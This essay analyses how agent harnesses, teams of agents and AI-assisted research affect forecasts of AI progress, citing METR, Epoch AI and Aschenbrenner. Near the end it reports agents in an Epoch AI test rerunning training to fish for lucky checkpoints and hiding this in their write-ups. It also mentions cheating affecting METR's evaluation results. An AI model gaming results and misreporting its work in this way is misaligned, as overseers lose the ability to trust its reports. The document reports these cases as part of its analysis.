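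The measure can also give implausible results. Google trained a version of PaLM on carefully cleaned scientific text and had it take a majority vote over several answers. Davidson and colleagues estimated the combined gain at 6 on school mathematics, 12 on a test of scientific knowledge and 1.2 million on competition mathematics. They considered some of their estimates implausibly high. A huge figure can result from a very good technique, or from a test on which extra training compute barely raises scores, so that matching even a modest improvement would take an enormous amount of compute.

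The measure doesn't work for many agent tasks. No amount of training lets a bare model open a file or run a program, so C′ doesn't exist. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing two agent designs instead, but had little data for that comparison.

Even then, the answer would depend on how many attempts the tester allowed. On the legal cases in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, a small model with an optimised harness beat a model several times its size on the first attempt but fell slightly behind it by the 64th. The harness therefore helped more than the larger model's extra training with one attempt, but probably less with 64.

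Davidson and colleagues thought that multiplying the gains from different techniques gives far too high a total. For example, multiplying 9 for chain of thought, 26 for a checker and 20 for a set of tools would make the three together equivalent to 4,680 times the training compute. They suspected that each further technique adds less when all of them serve the same task.

Overlap between improvements is one likely reason their combined gain is smaller than the product of their separate gains. Suppose each tenfold increase in training compute corrects 10 more answers on a test of 100 questions, and each of two prompts also corrects 10. Each prompt is then worth 10 times the compute, and multiplying the two gains gives 100 times. But if both prompts correct 8 of the same answers, together they correct only 12, which is worth about 16 times the compute.

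DeepMind added six techniques to its programming model AlphaCode, one after another, and measured the share of problems that a version with a billion weights solved. The share rose from 6.7 to 12.2 percent overall, but it fell slightly after three of the six additions.

Techniques can also help each other. For example, a command line is more useful to an agent that remembers what it has already tried. A forecaster therefore has to test a combination to know how much it helps. The largest gains in the survey came from combinations, though Davidson and colleagues placed little confidence in those estimates.

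### A single step or a steady rise

Eli and Joel, working with the risk-assessment group SaferAI, later extended the 2023 analysis to try to estimate how these gains grow over time. They wanted to know how much more capable a model might become after somebody released or stole its weights. They called their estimates very rough and concluded mainly that the data were insufficient. They wanted experiments on how well the techniques combine, and direct tests of dangerous abilities instead of an average converted into compute.

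How harness gains affect a forecast depends largely on whether they will continue. Davidson and colleagues thought that majority voting and picking the best of several answers might be "one time gains", because there may not be a much better way to choose among answers. But they expected tools, prompts and agent designs to keep improving.

Suppose better training is worth a fourfold increase in compute every year. The next table compares this trend alone with two others. In one, a better harness adds a one-time tenfold gain at the start. In the other, harnesses improve threefold every year, and we assume for simplicity that the gains multiply.

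| | Training alone | One tenfold step | Threefold gain every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 4 | 40 | 12 |
| After 2 years | 16 | 160 | 144 |
| After 5 years | 1,024 | 10,240 | 248,832 |
| Years to reach 1,000 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Years to reach 1 million | 10.0 | 8.3 | 5.6 |

The tenfold step brings every later date forward by the same amount, about 20 months. The threefold yearly gain makes the trend steeper, so it saves a little over two years on the way to 1,000 and more than four on the way to a million. After two years the totals are nearly the same, so a forecaster who compared only the start and end of that period could not tell which trend was under way.

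Harnesses produce the steeper trend only if the gain they provide grows with each new model, say from a factor of 10 to 30 to 90. If the gain is a factor of 10 for both this year's model and next year's, agents stay ahead of bare models by the same factor and the slope doesn't change. If the factor shrinks, agents improve more slowly than the models inside them.

Most self-improvement loops with a fixed model have levelled off, which looks more like a one-time gain than continuing growth. But those experiments lasted days or weeks, and developers often replace a model within months. A forecast over several years depends more on whether the benefit of a good harness grows or shrinks from one model to the next.

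### Do newer models absorb the harness?

There is a good case that the benefit of a better harness shrinks as models improve. Chain of thought began as a prompting trick and became part of training. In Ramp's programming comparison, stronger models tended to lose less when they moved to a generic harness. In *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*, Dickson (2026) describes a Shandong University study that also supports this. The researchers ran five models in three harnesses on nearly 500 software tasks. Success rates in the most elaborate and most minimal harnesses were equivalent to within 5 percentage points, although the third harness did worse.

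An average score could hide differences in which tasks each harness solves. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the result for a median of 13 percent of tasks, and rerunning the same harness also altered it for 13 percent. Most of what looked like a special strength of one harness may therefore have been luck.

This result fits the view that models can now do on their own what elaborate programming harnesses used to help them do, but a comparison made at one time can't show that the difference used to be larger. OpenAI's own harness gave a smaller advantage with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-5, which is better evidence of a decline, though it comes from one company's models on one benchmark.

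Forecasters can easily count a harness's gain twice when the next model absorbs it. Suppose a bare model scores 40 this year and a harness adds 20 points. Next year's model has learned to do what the harness did, so it scores 60 alone and 62 in the harness. A forecaster who expected bare models to reach 60 and added the same 20 points for the harness would have predicted 80.

Some parts of a harness are harder to train into a model's weights. Training can teach a model to plan, check its work or search more carefully, but it can't supply documents written after training or the contents of a file the model has never opened. It also can't restore reasoning that the harness has deleted, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

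The opposing argument is that better models make new kinds of harness possible. Davidson and colleagues noted that chain of thought helped large models more than small ones, and that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools. Meta-Harness is a more recent example, because its search needs a coding agent that can rewrite whole programs.

One reason to expect this is that small differences in reliability compound over many steps. Suppose a project has 100 steps, each of which has to succeed. If the agents get each step right 95 percent of the time, the project succeeds about 0.6 percent of the time. If they get each step right 99.5 percent of the time, it succeeds about 61 percent of the time. A modest improvement in the weights can therefore turn a large system from useless to useful, and until then nobody has much reason to build it.

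The two cases are compatible. Newer models may need less help with a single programming task while getting much more from systems that older models couldn't have run. A forecast based only on short-task benchmarks would then include the gains that are shrinking but not those that are growing.

### Teams of agents

The largest systems so far are teams of agents working on mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or 100 years for one agent running continuously.

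The team was clearly faster than one agent would have been, but speed alone doesn't show that teamwork made a new kind of problem solvable. If the agents mostly tried separate ideas, the result is large-scale repeated sampling. If they divided up the proof and built on one another's partial results, working as a team added something that 10,000 separate attempts would have lacked. Mathematics suits both approaches because a computer can check formal proofs and pick out a correct one from thousands of wrong ones.

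The origin of the method is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted it after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. The answer affects how much credit the agents should get for the insight.

Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem is easier to interpret. According to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, so the agents had to translate a very long existing argument into a form that a computer can check. This job is close to ideal for a team because it divides into many smaller statements that can be checked separately.

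No published experiment seems to have tested a single agent on either of these problems with the same weights and the same total computation, so nobody outside the companies can say how much of the achievement came from the team and how much from the model.

The command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.1 allows a comparison on much smaller tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has an "ultra" setting that lets it start subagents and hand work to them. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that the model scored 88.8 percent alone and about 92 percent with subagents. The team therefore solved more than a quarter of the tasks that the single agent failed. But subagents use extra computation, and other researchers found that repeated attempts with an unchanged harness could beat a redesigned one on the same benchmark. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, also doubted that the model's record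 there reflected its general strength.

A forecast of team performance is partly a forecast of spending. Going from 10 agents to 10,000 multiplies the bill by about 1,000, and no company can do that every year if prices stay the same. If the price of a given level of AI performance keeps falling about tenfold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, a fixed budget will pay for ten times as many agents each year. Whether ten times as many agents achieve much more depends on how well the problem can be divided among them.

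### What time horizons measure

One of the best-known trends in AI progress already combines models with harnesses. METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability, usually 50 percent, where length means how long the task takes people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers gave people and agents a set of 170 tasks. They timed the people who succeeded, recorded how often each agent succeeded, and fitted a curve that is roughly

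chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's horizon, and β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the agent completes 80 percent of half-hour tasks, 50 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks.

Each agent in the study consisted of a model and a scaffold, so its horizon measures the two together. Suppose a new harness raises an agent's success rate from 40 to 60 percent on tasks of one length. Its odds of success rise from 2:3 to 3:2, and if β is 1, its horizon becomes 2.25 times as long. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year. At that pace, the new harness would equal about four months of progress.

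In February 2026 METR (2026) checked whether its own harnesses were limiting models' performance. One of them, ReAct, is a very simple loop in which the agent takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Another, Triframe, consults an adviser subagent before every action. METR compared these with Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, and with OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5. Neither commercial harness produced a longer horizon than METR's default.

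METR's harnesses worked about as well as the developers' for those two models, so using the developers' harnesses would probably not have raised the trend. Harnesses may still matter to the trend, because METR's were already good enough to give the models tools and a usable record of their work, and the test covered only two models on one set of tasks.

If a tester keeps a simple harness unchanged for years, the trend will leave out most harness progress, except what developers train into the weights. If the tester upgrades the harness along with the models, the trend will combine harness and model progress. Extra test-time compute also affects the trend. The forum post suggests that it may be temporarily speeding up the growth of horizons, in which case the tenfold rate would not be safe to project far ahead.

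Other evaluation choices can matter more than the harness. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, a factor of over 20, depending on how METR detected and treated cheating, according to Buntz. The rule for stopping a run also affects scores. Arjmandi found that 22 of 81 runs that hit the time limit had already produced a working repair. These problems are growing as models improve. In METR's latest update on the subject, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

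### Aschenbrenner's "unhobbling"

The best-known forecast to treat such gains as a separate source of progress is *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expected training compute to grow roughly threefold each year and better algorithms to multiply its effect by about three again, for a combined gain of about tenfold a year. His third source of progress was "unhobbling", which meant removing the restrictions that keep a model from using what it has learned. A chatbot is hobbled, for example, if it has to answer at once, remembers nothing and can't use a computer.

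Aschenbrenner gave no yearly rate for unhobbling. He treated it as a set of large steps that would turn chatbots into agents. He thought that by 2027 these agents might resemble remote workers who could join a company and take on whole projects.

The general direction of the forecast has held up well. Models now reason at length before answering, use computers and work for hours or days as agents. The forecast's idea that models could get far more out of test-time compute was particularly good, since systems built around long reasoning soon became standard.

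But much of this progress, including the habit of reasoning at length, came from training. METR found in 2024 that further training helped GPT-4 far more than harness work did. Aschenbrenner had counted this kind of training as unhobbling, so its large role doesn't contradict him, but the success of his forecast is not good evidence for large gains from the harness alone.

His three sources have also proved hard to count separately. Retained reasoning helped GPT-6 Astra a great deal because OpenAI had trained the model to reason and use its earlier reasoning. The same setting would do little for a model that hardly reasoned. A forecaster who assigned part of the gain to algorithms and part to unhobbling would have to divide a gain that depended on both.

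### From better harnesses to faster research

If agents help to train the next model, a single harness improvement could also change the slope of the trend being forecast. Suppose better algorithms improve models threefold a year, and a new harness makes the researchers 20 percent faster for as long as they use it. The benefit of the harness then grows every year. After five years, the researchers have made six years of progress, so the total gain from algorithms is 729-fold instead of 243-fold.

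Part of this link already exists. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol throughout development, and that Sol further trained the smaller model Luna from a fairly vague prompt. This training changed Luna's weights without requiring any change to Sol's.

The best evidence on the size of the effect is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026 after about 11 weeks of access to internal data. Mowshowitz quotes it at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models on the company's combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had about doubled in speed, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

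METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. On a simple reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, the use of AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase.

Staff reported far larger effects on their own work. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reported that in informal polls, staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. The estimates are still compatible with the company moving only twice as fast, because if 55 percent of the work takes a twelfth of the time and the rest takes as long as before, the total time falls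 by about half.

There are also good reasons to be cautious about the doubling. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. Scripps News also reported some disagreement within METR.

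A bigger limitation for the question of leverage is that the published findings measure the effect of AI as a whole. Anthropic's staff had better models in late 2026 than a year earlier, and probably better harnesses and more practice. An earlier forum post, *My picture of the present in AI*, estimated that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 times as fast some months later. It attributed this to more capable models, better tools and people learning to use them, but did not say how much each contributed. To separate these effects, a company would have to give some of its researchers the new model in last year's harness.

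Staff told METR that most of the speed-up also still came from AI helping people rather than from fully autonomous work, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. Agents could improve the weights in a loop without people only if they could carry out a whole research project.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of this ability by Epoch AI. The agents had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that their models had never seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access.

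Neither agent came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's improvement, but it made training much slower. The part of Sol's result that followed the rules achieved 15 percent at equal training times. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both hid or played down this practice in their write-ups, so a person would have had to check all their work before relying on it.

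Epoch AI also tested newer models that had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the published method, but it still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 started to rebuild the method and gave up after several disappointing experiments. These agents didn't need a new idea, so at least part of their difficulty was in carrying one out. A harness might help with that, for example by requiring a fixed number of repeated runs or by preventing an agent from dropping a method after a few bad results.

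Another experiment, described in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, found similar weaknesses. A team based at Princeton gave agents six days, thousands of dollars of computing and the research questions from two unpublished papers. The papers' authors rejected both of the agents' reports. The agents had spent less than half of their budget for model calls, and they abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first day. A harness could show an agent how much money and time it has left. Writing one that identifies which promising idea to keep working on would be harder, and the agents lacked that judgement too.

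The choice of model matters when agents do AI research. Prime Intellect, a company that develops open AI systems, set several models to improve a training method on their own. None found a fundamentally new method, but the models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. These differences come mostly from the weights, which suggests that a better harness alone would not close the gap between the weaker and stronger models.

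Recombining known methods can still speed up research, because much of the work of improving a model is running experiments, fixing code and tuning what already exists. METR's findings are about this kind of progress, while the Epoch AI test is about inventing something new, so they don't conflict. A forecaster can reasonably assume that agents with fixed weights already help people produce better weights. How much of that help comes from the harness is still unknown. The most direct way to find out would be to repeat Epoch AI's test with the same model in several harnesses.
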